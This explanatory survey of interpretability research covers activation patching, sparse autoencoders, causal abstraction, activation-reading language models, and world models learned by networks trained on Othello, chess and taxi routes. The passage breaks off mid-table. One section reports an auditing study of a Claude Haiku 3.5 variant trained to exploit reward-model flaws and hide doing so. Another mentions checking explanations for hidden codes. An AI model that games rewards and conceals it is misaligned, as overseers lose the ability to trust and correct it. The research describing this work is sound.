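Suppose a network's natural activations for some class of inputs fill a disc of radius 1, including the points (1, 0) and (0, 1). A researcher patches the first point by replacing its second number with the other point's. The result is (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. Grant and colleagues proved that patching eventually produces points outside almost any shape. They also measured three common kinds of intervention on real networks and found unnatural activations.

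An unnatural state is sometimes harmless. If the next layer multiplies activations by W, and the unnatural part v added to the natural activations h satisfies Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and the layer's output doesn't change. But an unnatural state can also activate a normally inactive pathway, so that the output changes as the researcher predicted but through a mechanism the network doesn't ordinarily use.

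Researchers dispute how often that happens. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes how one group showed that patching can succeed through a dormant pathway and another questioned how common this is in practice. The paper then builds a test for the problem by adding hidden pathways to real models. These pathways do not affect how the models respond to ordinary prompts. Since the researchers know where the pathways are, they can check whether a method for detecting misleading interventions catches the ones that work through them.

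Other researchers try to keep the activations natural. Grant and colleagues added a training penalty that keeps patched activations closer to ordinary ones. In a language model with 7 billion weights, the penalty did this without making the intervention less accurate. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes steering along the curve on which natural activations lie. If the activations for the hours of a clock form a ring, steering around the ring from three to nine passes through six, while steering in a straight line passes through the middle, which doesn't correspond to any hour.

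The effect of deleting a representation is also hard to interpret. A network may encode the same fact in several directions, so it can keep working after a researcher removes one of them. *Refit the Probe* (2026) therefore argues that removing a single direction doesn't test whether a network needs the information.

### Three features in two numbers

Probes and patching both start with a guess about what the network represents, while sparse autoencoders let researchers start with the activations. A network seems to represent far more features than it has neurons, which it can do if the features share neurons. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate those features.

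Take a layer with only two activations and three features, "key", "drawer" and "Maria", whose directions point 120 degrees apart:

key = (1, 0), drawer = (−0.5, 0.87), Maria = (−0.5, −0.87).

A feature's reading is found by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the feature's direction, adding the results and replacing any negative total with zero. If only "key" is active, the activations are (1, 0) and the readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If "key" and "drawer" are both active, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. If all three features are active, they cancel out and every reading is zero. The arrangement works only if few features are active at once.

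A sparse autoencoder looks for directions of this kind without knowing what they mean. It rebuilds the activations x from a large dictionary of directions dᵢ:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x)dᵢ,

where fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i, which is never negative. Its training loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖.

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises the total strength of the features, so most of them end up at zero. The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token.

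Activations rebuilt from the dictionaries missed up to 35 percent of the variance in the real ones. In the largest dictionary, 65 percent of the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. According to Anthropic, finding every feature with this method would have taken far more computing power than training Claude did. The loss also doesn't reward features for being understandable to people. Someone has to name each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it, and the name may describe something that only tends to occur alongside what actually activates the feature.

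A list of features also doesn't explain how they produce an answer, so researchers use a related tool called a transcoder. It takes the input to part of a network and predicts that part's output, again using a few active features. Researchers can then replace the original neurons with transcoders and calculate how much each feature contributes to later ones. For example, if a "Texas" feature has a strength of 4, and the weight from it to a feature that promotes "Austin" is 0.5, it contributes 2 to that feature. An attribution graph is a diagram of the largest contributions for one prompt.

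*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) uses the best-known case as its standard for a good explanation. Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A graph of the model's internal steps suggested that a "Texas" feature became active first and then led to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and put in one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the graph had been wrong about the middle step, the intervention would probably have failed.

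The graph describes the transcoders, a stand-in trained to match the original network's outputs, but the stand-in could produce those outputs through different computations. Šekrst and Geld accept that the Dallas experiment reduces this worry, because the answer "Sacramento" came from the real model, but the feature that the researchers changed was still part of the stand-in. They also note that each graph takes a lot of human effort, which makes the method hard to use on a model that answers billions of prompts.

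By 2026, researchers judged dictionaries less by how sensible the features looked and more by whether they helped someone discover something true about a model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports such a test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. The model had been trained on invented documents that described flaws in the reward models that score an AI's answers during training, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Further training had taught it to exploit these flaws and hide that it was doing so. An AI agent then had to find the cause of Haiku's odd behaviour.

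Giving the agent a sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help. The agent found a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for exploiting a reward model. In an earlier study, an agent succeeded with a sparse autoencoder, but only one whose training text included the invented documents. This suggests that a sparse autoencoder can miss a concept that is important to the model but rare in the autoencoder's training text. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) still called sparse autoencoders valuable and presented a new kind.

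### Eight o'clock plus seven

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) went much further than listing features in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They fully reverse engineered small transformers that had learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 7 = 3. The transformers did the same kind of arithmetic with 113 hours instead of 12.

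The network turns each number into an angle. With p hours on the clock and a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle ωa, where ω = 2πk/p. The network represents this angle by its cosine and sine, does the same for b, and combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos ω(a + b) = cos ωa cos ωb − sin ωa sin ωb

sin ω(a + b) = sin ωa cos ωb + cos ωa sin ωb

It then gives every possible answer c a score:

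cos ω(a + b − c) = cos ω(a + b) cos ωc + sin ω(a + b) sin ωc.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which happens when c is the right answer.

On the 12-hour clock with k = 1, each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 becomes 240 degrees and 7 becomes 210. The identities give a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1 for the sum, which correspond to 90 degrees, or three o'clock. The answer 3 scores 1, but 2 and 4 score nearly as high, at 0.87. A second frequency separates them. With k = 5, each hour is 150 degrees, and the right answer still scores 1, but its neighbours score −0.87. Adding the two scores gives 2 for the right answer, 0 for its neighbours and at most 1 for any other number. The network used several frequencies in the same way.

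This explanation is stronger evidence than a probe or a steering experiment provides, because it covers every step from input to output and, as *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) notes, researchers can follow the steps in the weights and activations. The explanation also showed why the network seemed to begin answering new sums correctly all at once, long after memorising its examples. Nanda and colleagues found that the trigonometric circuit had been growing gradually before that. Performance on new sums jumped when training removed the memorised answers that had been interfering with it.

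No one has explained a large language model this completely. Even for clock arithmetic, different networks can use different methods. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes how later researchers found networks that used a different algorithm, which they called "pizza", and others that ran several algorithms in parallel.

### Testing a stated algorithm

Causal abstraction is a formal way to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. It requires that changing a step in the algorithm and changing the matching part of the network always have the same effect on the answer.

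Suppose a network receives four items and has to answer "yes" if the items match within both pairs or within neither, and "no" otherwise. The proposed algorithm checks whether the left pair matches, then whether the right pair does, and compares the results. For A, A, B, C, the left pair matches and the right doesn't, so the answer is "no". For D, E, F, F, the left pair doesn't match. If someone replaces the left-pair result for A, A, B, C with this one, the algorithm treats neither pair as matching and the answer becomes "yes".

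The researcher now makes the same change in the network. A map φ rearranges the activations so that one block of numbers should hold the left-hand result. With D as a table that selects that block and I as one that selects everything, the new activations are

h′ = φ⁻¹[(I − D)φ(h₁) + Dφ(h₂)],

where h₁ comes from the first input and h₂ from the second. In words, the researcher copies the block across and leaves the rest alone. If the network really uses the algorithm, its answer should also change to "yes". The share of such tests in which the network and the algorithm agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

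Several different explanations can match a network perfectly. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough to check every subset of its neurons. They tested only two candidate algorithms, and both matched the network perfectly, each in several different parts of it. When they looked for circuits first, they found many that reproduced the network's behaviour by themselves, and several valid interpretations of a given circuit.

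Méloux and colleagues suggest that this may not matter if a researcher only wants to predict or control the network. A researcher who wants the one true explanation will need stricter criteria or several kinds of evidence that agree. XOR is also an extreme case, because it has only four possible inputs and so rival algorithms have few chances to differ. But the result means that a claim about a network's exact algorithm is riskier than a claim that the network represents and uses a certain fact. For example, several algorithms for a board game might all depend on the position of the pieces.

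A more serious difficulty is that the map φ can be too powerful. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if φ can be as complicated as the researcher likes, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. The proof needs only fairly mild assumptions, mainly that different inputs still produce different activations. Like a powerful probe, a powerful enough map can then do the computation itself. It can in effect identify the input, work out what the algorithm would do and supply activations that produce that answer.

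This happens in practice too. Sutter and colleagues gave language models sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should end with "Juana". With a complicated map, a simple algorithm for the task matched even models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The agreement was 100 percent on test sentences that weren't used to train the map.

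The natural response is to restrict the map, for example by requiring it to be linear. A linear map came close to perfect agreement only for the fully trained version of a model with 410 million weights, so it could distinguish a model that had learned the task from one that hadn't. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that no one had yet found a pretrained language model that used a non-linear representation of a variable in this causal sense. Researchers can also run the same test on an untrained network as a control, since a method that succeeds there isn't measuring what the network learned.

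*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even some linear maps can join causally unrelated features into something that behaves like the variable the researcher had in mind. In one experiment, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The most restricted maps avoid this problem but fail on tasks where the network's representation is more complicated. Researchers have no agreed rule for how much freedom to allow a map, and a careful researcher has to check each case for such false pathways.

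### Asking a copy of the model

Most of these tools can only confirm or reject an idea a researcher already has. Some recent methods train a language model to describe activations in words. These methods are much easier to use, but their descriptions are weaker evidence than a successful intervention.

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs from copies of the models they wanted to study. The prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the software adds an activation v from the other model to the oracle's own activation h, scaled to the same length:

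h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

The researchers trained the oracle on about a million examples with known answers, such as whether a review was positive or what text came just before the activations. They then tested it on a new task, using 20 models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that looked inside the model.

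But a question can suggest its own answer. If someone asks whether a model thinks the user is Russian, an oracle might guess from the question. The answers can also be too vague to test. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a study of safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check.

Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, don't require researchers to pose a question. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a short description z. Another, the reconstructor, turns the description back into an activation R(z). Training rewards descriptions that make the error ‖h − R(z)‖² small. The trained systems recovered 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activations. Because the error doesn't depend on whether people can read the description, the researchers first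 trained the verbalizer on summaries written by Claude, then penalised it for drifting too far from that style.

The researchers shuffled the descriptions, paraphrased them, and translated them into French. Each change made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so the verbalizer's wording probably didn't contain a hidden code. They also tested whether editing a description could change what Claude wrote. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the description of its activations at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with other words to match, then turned both versions into activations and steered Claude with the difference. Claude then ended the second line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

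Many details in the descriptions were false. For a text about Korean history, one description named a historical source that did not appear in the text. Broad themes were more reliable than details, as were claims that recurred at neighbouring words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore treat the descriptions as a source of ideas to test by other methods.

Šekrst and Geld think there is a more fundamental problem than mistakes. A description that lets the reconstructor recover an activation may not explain what the activation does, just as a number plate identifies a car without describing it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this by comparing true descriptions with others. True descriptions always beat descriptions of different activations, but they beat fluent descriptions with one, two or four false claims only 56 to 64 percent of the time, where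 guessing would give 50 percent.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that training made descriptions of activations more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also added more unsupported details. The paper's version, Flow-NLA, models the whole range of activations that would fit a description instead of a single best guess. It kept the gain in usefulness, and invented details increased more slowly.

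The descriptions might also reveal nothing beyond the text the model had just read. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that a model given only the text matched or beat earlier methods on some standard tests. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, designed harder tests. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to guess facts such as an essay writer's native language. For almost every way of phrasing the request, it did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the essay. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so the clues were in the essay. Qwen's activations apparently contained information about these clues that Qwen couldn't report when asked directly.

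Bazzani and Mossing found that with more training, the descriptions became worse at revealing some facts, such as the period of a book, even as the reconstructions kept improving. Rewarding true claims briefly at the end of training made the descriptions more accurate, but rewarding them throughout made the descriptions vague. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a study in which several ways of reading activations, including these autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behavior.

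If an activation oracle doesn't mention something, that isn't evidence that the activations lack it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what the activations represent from what an oracle can put into words, and reports oracles that fail to describe particular concepts.

The descriptions have already been useful as a source of ideas, however. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions showed that Claude was representing the user as a native speaker of that language long before it replied, even when the prompt gave no good reason to think so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that someone had translated the questions in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

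## Do networks trained only on game moves learn the game?

A board game lets researchers check a network's activations against a known answer. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) proposed training language models on chess moves for this reason, and used prompts in chess notation to test what the models tracked. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) looked inside a network trained on moves from Othello, which has simpler rules than chess but far too many possible games to memorise.

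Othello starts with four discs in the middle of an 8 × 8 board, black on D4 and E5 and white on D5 and E4. A player must place each new disc so that it traps a straight line of opposing discs between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. For instance, if Black opens at E3, the white disc on E4 is trapped between the black discs on E3 and E5 and turns black.

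Li and colleagues generated 20 million Othello games of random legal moves and wrote each one as a list of squares. They trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move. The data didn't include the rules or a description of the board, and the tokens didn't show that C4 is next to B4 and far from H8. Because the moves were random, the model could learn which moves were legal but not any strategy.

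On new games, Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent for the same network before training. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another copy on data with no games that opened at C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on games it hadn't seen was still 0.02 percent.

They then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20 percent of squares, not much better than the rate of about 27 percent on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong on only 1.7 percent of squares at the trained network's seventh layer, compared with about 26 percent on an untrained network.

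The probe was powerful enough that it might have worked out the board itself rather than read it from the network. Mitchell recalls in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that she was unimpressed for this reason. However, the same kind of probe couldn't recover the board from the untrained network.

The editing experiment is harder to dismiss. Suppose Black has opened at E3, so White can legally play D3, F3 or F5. A researcher then changes the network's activations so that the probe reads E4 as white instead of black, without changing the list of moves the network was given. On the edited board, F3 is no longer legal, D3 and F5 still are, and C4, E2 and E6 become legal. If the network uses the encoded board, its predictions should change to match.

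Li and colleagues made 1,000 edits of this kind and counted the legal moves that the network missed plus the illegal ones it included. It averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. They also tried 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, and the average was 0.06. No game in the training data led to these boards, so the network can't have memorised their legal moves.

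### Mine and yours

The linear probes failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled the discs as "mine" or "yours", where "mine" means the colour of the player whose turn it is. With these labels, a linear probe classified 99.6 percent of squares correctly, compared with at most 75 percent using black and white.

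The two codes contain the same information for anyone who knows whose turn it is, but a linear probe can't convert one into the other. Let m be 1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be 1 if that player is Black and −1 if White. The disc's colour is then

c = m × t,

where 1 means black and −1 means white. A linear probe can add m and t in any proportions but can't multiply them, and no weighted sum gets all four combinations right. It can still recognise empty squares, which make up about half the board over a whole game. If it guesses the colour of the rest, it should be right about 75 percent of the time, which is roughly what happened.

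"Mine" and "yours" also suit the task better. With these labels, the rule for a legal move is the same for both players, so the network can use one set of calculations for every turn. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that attended only to one player's moves, switching players each turn. They concluded that the categories that seem natural to a researcher may not be the ones the network uses. A poor result from a probe may therefore mean only that the researcher chose the wrong labels.

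The simpler encoding also made the activations easier to edit. Li and colleagues had to adjust them repeatedly in small steps, whereas Nanda and colleagues just added the "mine" or "yours" direction for a square. This left 0.10 errors per position, and adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc left 0.02. Mitchell reports that she and some collaborators tried to disprove the linear result and failed, which made her reconsider. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of different designs on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the board layout.

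Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about the middle of the game, the legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board. This became more common towards the end. The order should be the reverse if the network works out the board first and then the legal moves. When few squares are empty, most of them are legal, so a simpler rule may be enough. However, editing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions in late positions, so the network seems to use both the board and a simpler rule.

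### If A4 was just played

A year later, a group of researchers working in a training programme with Nanda studied how the network computes the state of the board. Their report, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, argued that the network uses many narrow rules, each for a small part of the board, rather than a single procedure for flipping discs.

One neuron in an early layer roughly follows the rule that if the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 belong to the player who just moved. This is often right, because a disc on A4 often traps the discs on B4 and C4 against one on D4, leaving all four the same colour. But A4 might have been legal because it trapped discs on a diagonal, with nothing trapped in the row. The rule is then wrong, and other rules have to outweigh it.

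A person who knows Othello has one rule for trapping discs and can apply it anywhere. Mitchell thinks the network's representation may be closer to Ptolemy's epicycles than to an orrery, because it predicts accurately but would be hard to adapt to a ten-by-ten board. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues describe something similar in language models, where individual neurons respond to sums whose answers fall in a certain range or fit a certain pattern of digits.

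In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the network such rules explain. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict how active it would be. In layer 5, the trees fitted 913 of the 2,048 neurons well. Replacing those neurons with their trees left the network's predictions mostly intact, while deleting the neurons made the predictions much worse.

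Singh and colleagues also switched off only the neurons that responded to one pattern, such as a particular diagonal that makes a move legal. For squares outside the middle of the board, this cut the move's probability to less than a hundredth of its original value in 7.7 percent of positions with that pattern, compared with 0.8 percent of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons therefore work as their rules describe, but the move usually kept much of its probability, so other parts of the network must be doing the same job.

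### Many rules, one board

These findings show how the network gets its answers, and they are compatible with the network representing the board internally. The rules in the middle layers take the state of the squares as their input. A typical one is "this square is empty, the next one along the diagonal is yours, and the one after that is mine". This is the rule of Othello applied to one place, so it is always right. Only the rules that build the board, such as the one about A4, are heuristics in the sense of being right most of the time.

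The design of a transformer also gives a reason to expect such rules. A programmer would work out each new board from the previous board and the latest move. As Nanda and colleagues point out, a network can't do this for a whole game unless it has about as many layers as the game has moves. Othello-GPT has eight layers for up to 60 moves, so it has to work out the board from all the moves at once. A commenter on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* thought the network might already be close to the best solution its design allows. If so, the lack of a neat procedure is better evidence about what transformers can do than about whether this one represents the game.

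Later work found more order in the representation than a collection of separate rules would suggest. A linear probe has 192 directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three contents, and treats them as unrelated. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built a probe that has to describe squares and contents separately. It gives the combination of square s and content c the score

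rₛᵀ B f_c,

where rₛ is a list of numbers for the square, f_c is a list for "mine", "yours" or "empty", and B is a table computed from the activations. The same f_c has to serve for every square. This probe had little more than half as many adjustable numbers as the linear one, yet it also reached 99 percent accuracy. Edits based on it brought the errors close to zero, even when the researchers changed several squares at once.

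So the network's representations of "mine" on A4 and "mine" on G7 have something in common. The squares compressed much less. Each still needed a list of about 52 numbers, when 64 would be enough to make every square independent. The network could also still be using a messy set of rules to produce an orderly representation.

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on two games at once. In one variant of Othello, only the outermost trapped discs flip, and in another the trapped discs disappear. The networks used much the same board representation for both games. Editing that representation in one game with directions from a probe trained on the other worked nearly as well as using the game's own probe. A third variant kept the rules of Othello but scrambled the names of the squares. The two sets of probe directions looked unrelated at first, with a similarity of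 0.03, but a single rotation raised it to 0.98. Random directions given the same treatment reached 0.68. The network had evidently learned a structure that didn't depend on the names.

This answers part of Mitchell's objection. She wrote in her *Science* essay that a humanlike model of Othello would also include the rules, support reasoning about strategy and adapt to new versions of the game. Chawla and colleagues show that one representation can serve several versions, but their networks were trained on 20 million games of each. A person can start playing a new version as soon as they are told what has changed, for example that trapped discs now disappear.

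In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) measured the total probability that Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves. It rises during the game, reaching 7.1 percent by move 58. The low error rate of the network's top prediction had hidden this. They then gave the network games containing an illegal move. Linear probes could tell legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish three kinds of violation: playing on an occupied square, trapping none of the opponent's discs, and playing a move that only the other player could make.

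Cao and colleagues also found a weaker sign of illegal moves that can be detected without labelled examples. They measured how far the network's activations shifted from one turn to the next, and how that distance changed around a given move. A randomly chosen illegal move scored higher than a randomly chosen legal one about 68 percent of the time, or 75 percent with the best of eight sparse autoencoders. The activations carry information about whether a move broke the rules, but Cao and colleagues haven't yet tested whether the network uses it.

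### Who is playing

Random games make an unusually good training set because they cover many strange positions. Li and colleagues also trained a network on about 140,000 championship games, and it did worse than the one trained on random games. Its top prediction was an illegal move 5.17 percent of the time. This left open whether a network could learn a board from games that people play.

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the championship set was too small. He trained a 16-layer transformer to predict 16 million human chess games from the website Lichess, one character at a time. It made legal moves 99.8 percent of the time and won 64 percent of its games against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish, which is roughly as strong as a club player. In a sample of 100 of its games, all differed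 from every game in the training data by the tenth turn.

Linear probes correctly classified 99.6 percent of squares as empty or as holding one of 12 types of piece (six for each side). Probes on an untrained network scored 74.7 percent, which is high because so many squares are empty. If the errors were independent, 99.6 percent accuracy per square would mean getting all 64 squares right in only about 77 percent of positions.

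To test whether the model used this board, Karvonen found a piece that it was about to move and subtracted that piece from the activations. The edit raised the share of its moves that were legal on a board without the piece from 41 to 92 percent. Before the edit, most of the illegal moves were attempts to move the missing piece. The edit was imprecise, and deleting one pawn made the others less distinct.

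Human games, unlike random ones, depend on the players' skill. A probe could distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5 percent accuracy, compared with 69.3 percent for an untrained network. The model's training data didn't include ratings, but detecting that a player is weak makes that player's next move easier to predict.

Karvonen then steered the model by adding or subtracting a direction that represented skill. In normal games, adding it raised the win rate only slightly, from 69.6 to 72.3 percent, while subtracting it cut the rate to 11.9 percent. Adding it helped more in games that began with 20 random moves, where the win rate rose from 16.7 to 43.2 percent. One explanation is that a random opening resembles play by bad players, so the model predicts more bad moves, although it is capable of better ones. A model's level of play can therefore understate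 what it has learned about the game.

### An opponent that looks for illegal moves

A model that makes legal moves 99.8 percent of the time would still make at least one illegal move in about 18 percent of 100-move games, if its errors were independent. That rate could also hide gaps, because ordinary games might rarely reach the positions where the model is least reliable. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, set out to find those positions.

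They call a model sound if it predicts a legal move after every legal sequence, so a single illegal prediction shows that it isn't. In their tests, an attacker played White against the model and could make only legal moves. For each legal move, the strongest attacker checked how much probability the model would give to its most likely illegal reply, then played the move that made this probability highest. They repeated each test from 1,000 openings, each made up of ten moves from the training data.

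Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 models of the same size on six sets of games. Some models learned to predict the next move, while others learned to spread probability over all legal moves. They also trained a version of each type that had to report the board. The table gives the percentage of games in which the model made an illegal move when it chose each move at random from its four most likely predictions. It leaves out the board-reporting versions, whose results against the strongest attacker differed by less than four points.

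| Training games | Usual training, strongest attacker | Usual training, random opponent | Trained on all legal moves, strongest attacker | Trained on all legal moves, random opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 99.8 | 96.3 | 100 | 99.0 |
| 2 million random | 99.5 | 88.6 | 99.7 | 97.1 |
| 10 million random | 95.8 | 70.3 | 97.4 | 90.3 |
| 500,000 high-quality | 99.8 | 95.4 | 100 | 99.8 |
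| 8 million by chess engines | 78.7 | 32.6 | 98.1 | 92.6 |
| 16 million by people | 65.4 | 24.6 | 97.9 | 91.2 |

None of the models was sound. More data helped, and the model trained on 16 million human games looked best. When it always chose its top prediction, the strongest attacker beat it only about 38 percent of the time, partly because the tests began from familiar openings. When the tests began after 20 random legal moves, the attacker beat it 67 percent of the time, and after 60 random moves, 86 percent. A model trained on good games tends to choose from a few sensible moves, which keeps the game close to positions like those in its training data.

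The results for training on all legal moves are probably better than they look. Many of those models performed well until the game became longer than any in the training data, then failed suddenly. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the models don't have an abstract representation of the board, since the rules of chess don't change after move 150. But the failure may come from the models' GPT-2 design, which learns a separate set of numbers for each place in the sequence. Training never sets the numbers for places beyond the longest game.

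Most surprisingly, they claim that the boards read by probes have little to do with the predictions in most of the models. One attacker tried to force illegal moves by making the probe's board as wrong as possible, and it was often less effective than playing at random. Training models to report the board hardly improved them. In models trained on the three largest sets of games, when that attacker forced an illegal move, the move was legal on the probe's board only 2 to 19 percent of the time, so the activations usually contained enough information to rule out the move that the model made.

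Balogh and Jelasity's finding seems to contradict Karvonen, who changed the model's moves by changing its internal representation of the board. The results may differ because the two studies looked at different layers. Balogh and Jelasity's probes read the last layer, after which the network has almost nothing left to compute, so the board there could be left over from an earlier stage. Karvonen's probes were most accurate at the twelfth of 16 layers, and Karvonen intervened while the network could still use the result. Both findings would hold if chess models use a board in their middle layers, but unreliably and alongside other methods. Testing this would require editing the middle layers of the models that failed, just as they were about to make an illegal move.

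### Queen to c1

Google DeepMind gave its game-playing system AlphaZero the board and the rules, so researchers don't need to test whether it has them. AlphaZero became far stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, so it may represent ideas about chess that no person has had. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract some of these ideas and teach them to people.

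They assumed that a concept is a direction v in the activations of one layer, and looked for the simplest direction that fits a set of examples:

minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to the concept's constraints.

Here ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, so the solution tends to have few nonzero entries. The constraints can come from single positions or from whole sequences of moves. AlphaZero combines a network with a search through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues used both, so they could look for concepts behind a plan as well as features of one position.

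Most directions found this way would be useless or already familiar, so the researchers applied two filters. A concept had to be teachable, meaning that another AI system without it could learn it and do better on a related task. It also had to contain information present in the activations for AlphaZero's games but missing from those for human games. For each concept that passed both filters, they picked positions that illustrated it and turned them into puzzles.

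In one puzzle, most players would continue an attack on the king's side of the board by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to c1 so it can regroup its pieces on the other side. According to Schut and colleagues, this is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Many of the concepts similarly combined familiar ideas in ways that go against the usual principles of chess.

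Four of the world's top grandmasters attempted puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves in examples of the same concepts, and then attempted more puzzles. All four chose AlphaZero's move more often after studying the examples. Their comments also suggested that they understood and appreciated its plans.

Unlike a probe, this method can turn up ideas that nobody had thought to look for. But the study tested only four players. Because it compared them with their own earlier results, some of the improvement might have come from practice with that kind of puzzle. What they learned is also uncertain. The grandmasters saw positions and moves, never the directions in the network, so each had to work out a reason for moving the queen to c1, which may not be the one that AlphaZero's activations represent.

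## Can a model predict well without learning the underlying structure?

A model can sometimes predict well without learning the underlying structure. Suppose two players take turns dropping discs into a grid with seven columns, each 1,000 cells deep, until it is full. A move is legal if the column still has room. A program that picks a column at random, without looking at the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, use this game to show that a high rate of legal moves can be weak evidence that a model has learned the structure of a game. They designed tests that such a program would fail and applied them to transformers that had learned to give directions in Manhattan.

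### Two routes to one corner

The researchers' map of Manhattan has 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each training example began with a pickup point and a destination from real taxi records, followed by a list of compass directions such as N, NE or W. The records don't include the routes, so the researchers generated them. One training set used the shortest routes, another used the shortest routes after random changes to the length of each street, and a third used random routes. They trained transformers from scratch on each set to predict the next direction.

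All three networks did very well by the usual measures. Their top prediction was nearly always a legal turn. For new pairs of places, 96 to 99 percent of their complete routes were valid, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97 percent of the time. A linear probe on the last layer correctly identified the taxi's current intersection in more than 90 percent of examples.

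The new tests come from automata theory, the mathematics of systems with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. The state of a ride is the taxi's current intersection together with its destination. Let L(q) be the set of all legal continuations from state q. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, if q₁ and q₂ are different states in the most compact description of a system, then

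L(q₁) ≠ L(q₂).

Some sequence of moves is legal from one position but not from the other. That sequence may have to be long, so checking only the next move can miss a serious gap in what the model has learned.

Suppose a taxi can reach corner C by going north then east, or east then north. From C it can continue "north, north" but not "north, west". A network makes what Vafa and colleagues call a compression error if it accepts "north, west" after one of these routes and rejects it after the other, since both routes lead to the same corner. At another corner, D, both continuations are legal. A network that accepts the same continuations at C and D makes a distinction error, even though the next turn it predicts, north, is legal at both.

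A network counts as "accepting" a continuation if it gives every step a probability above 1 percent. The compression score is the share of cases in which the researchers found no mismatch between two routes to the same state. Distinction has two scores. Recall is the share of truly distinguishing continuations that the network uses to tell two states apart, and precision is the share of the network's distinctions that are real.

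| | Shortest routes | Altered shortest routes | Random routes |
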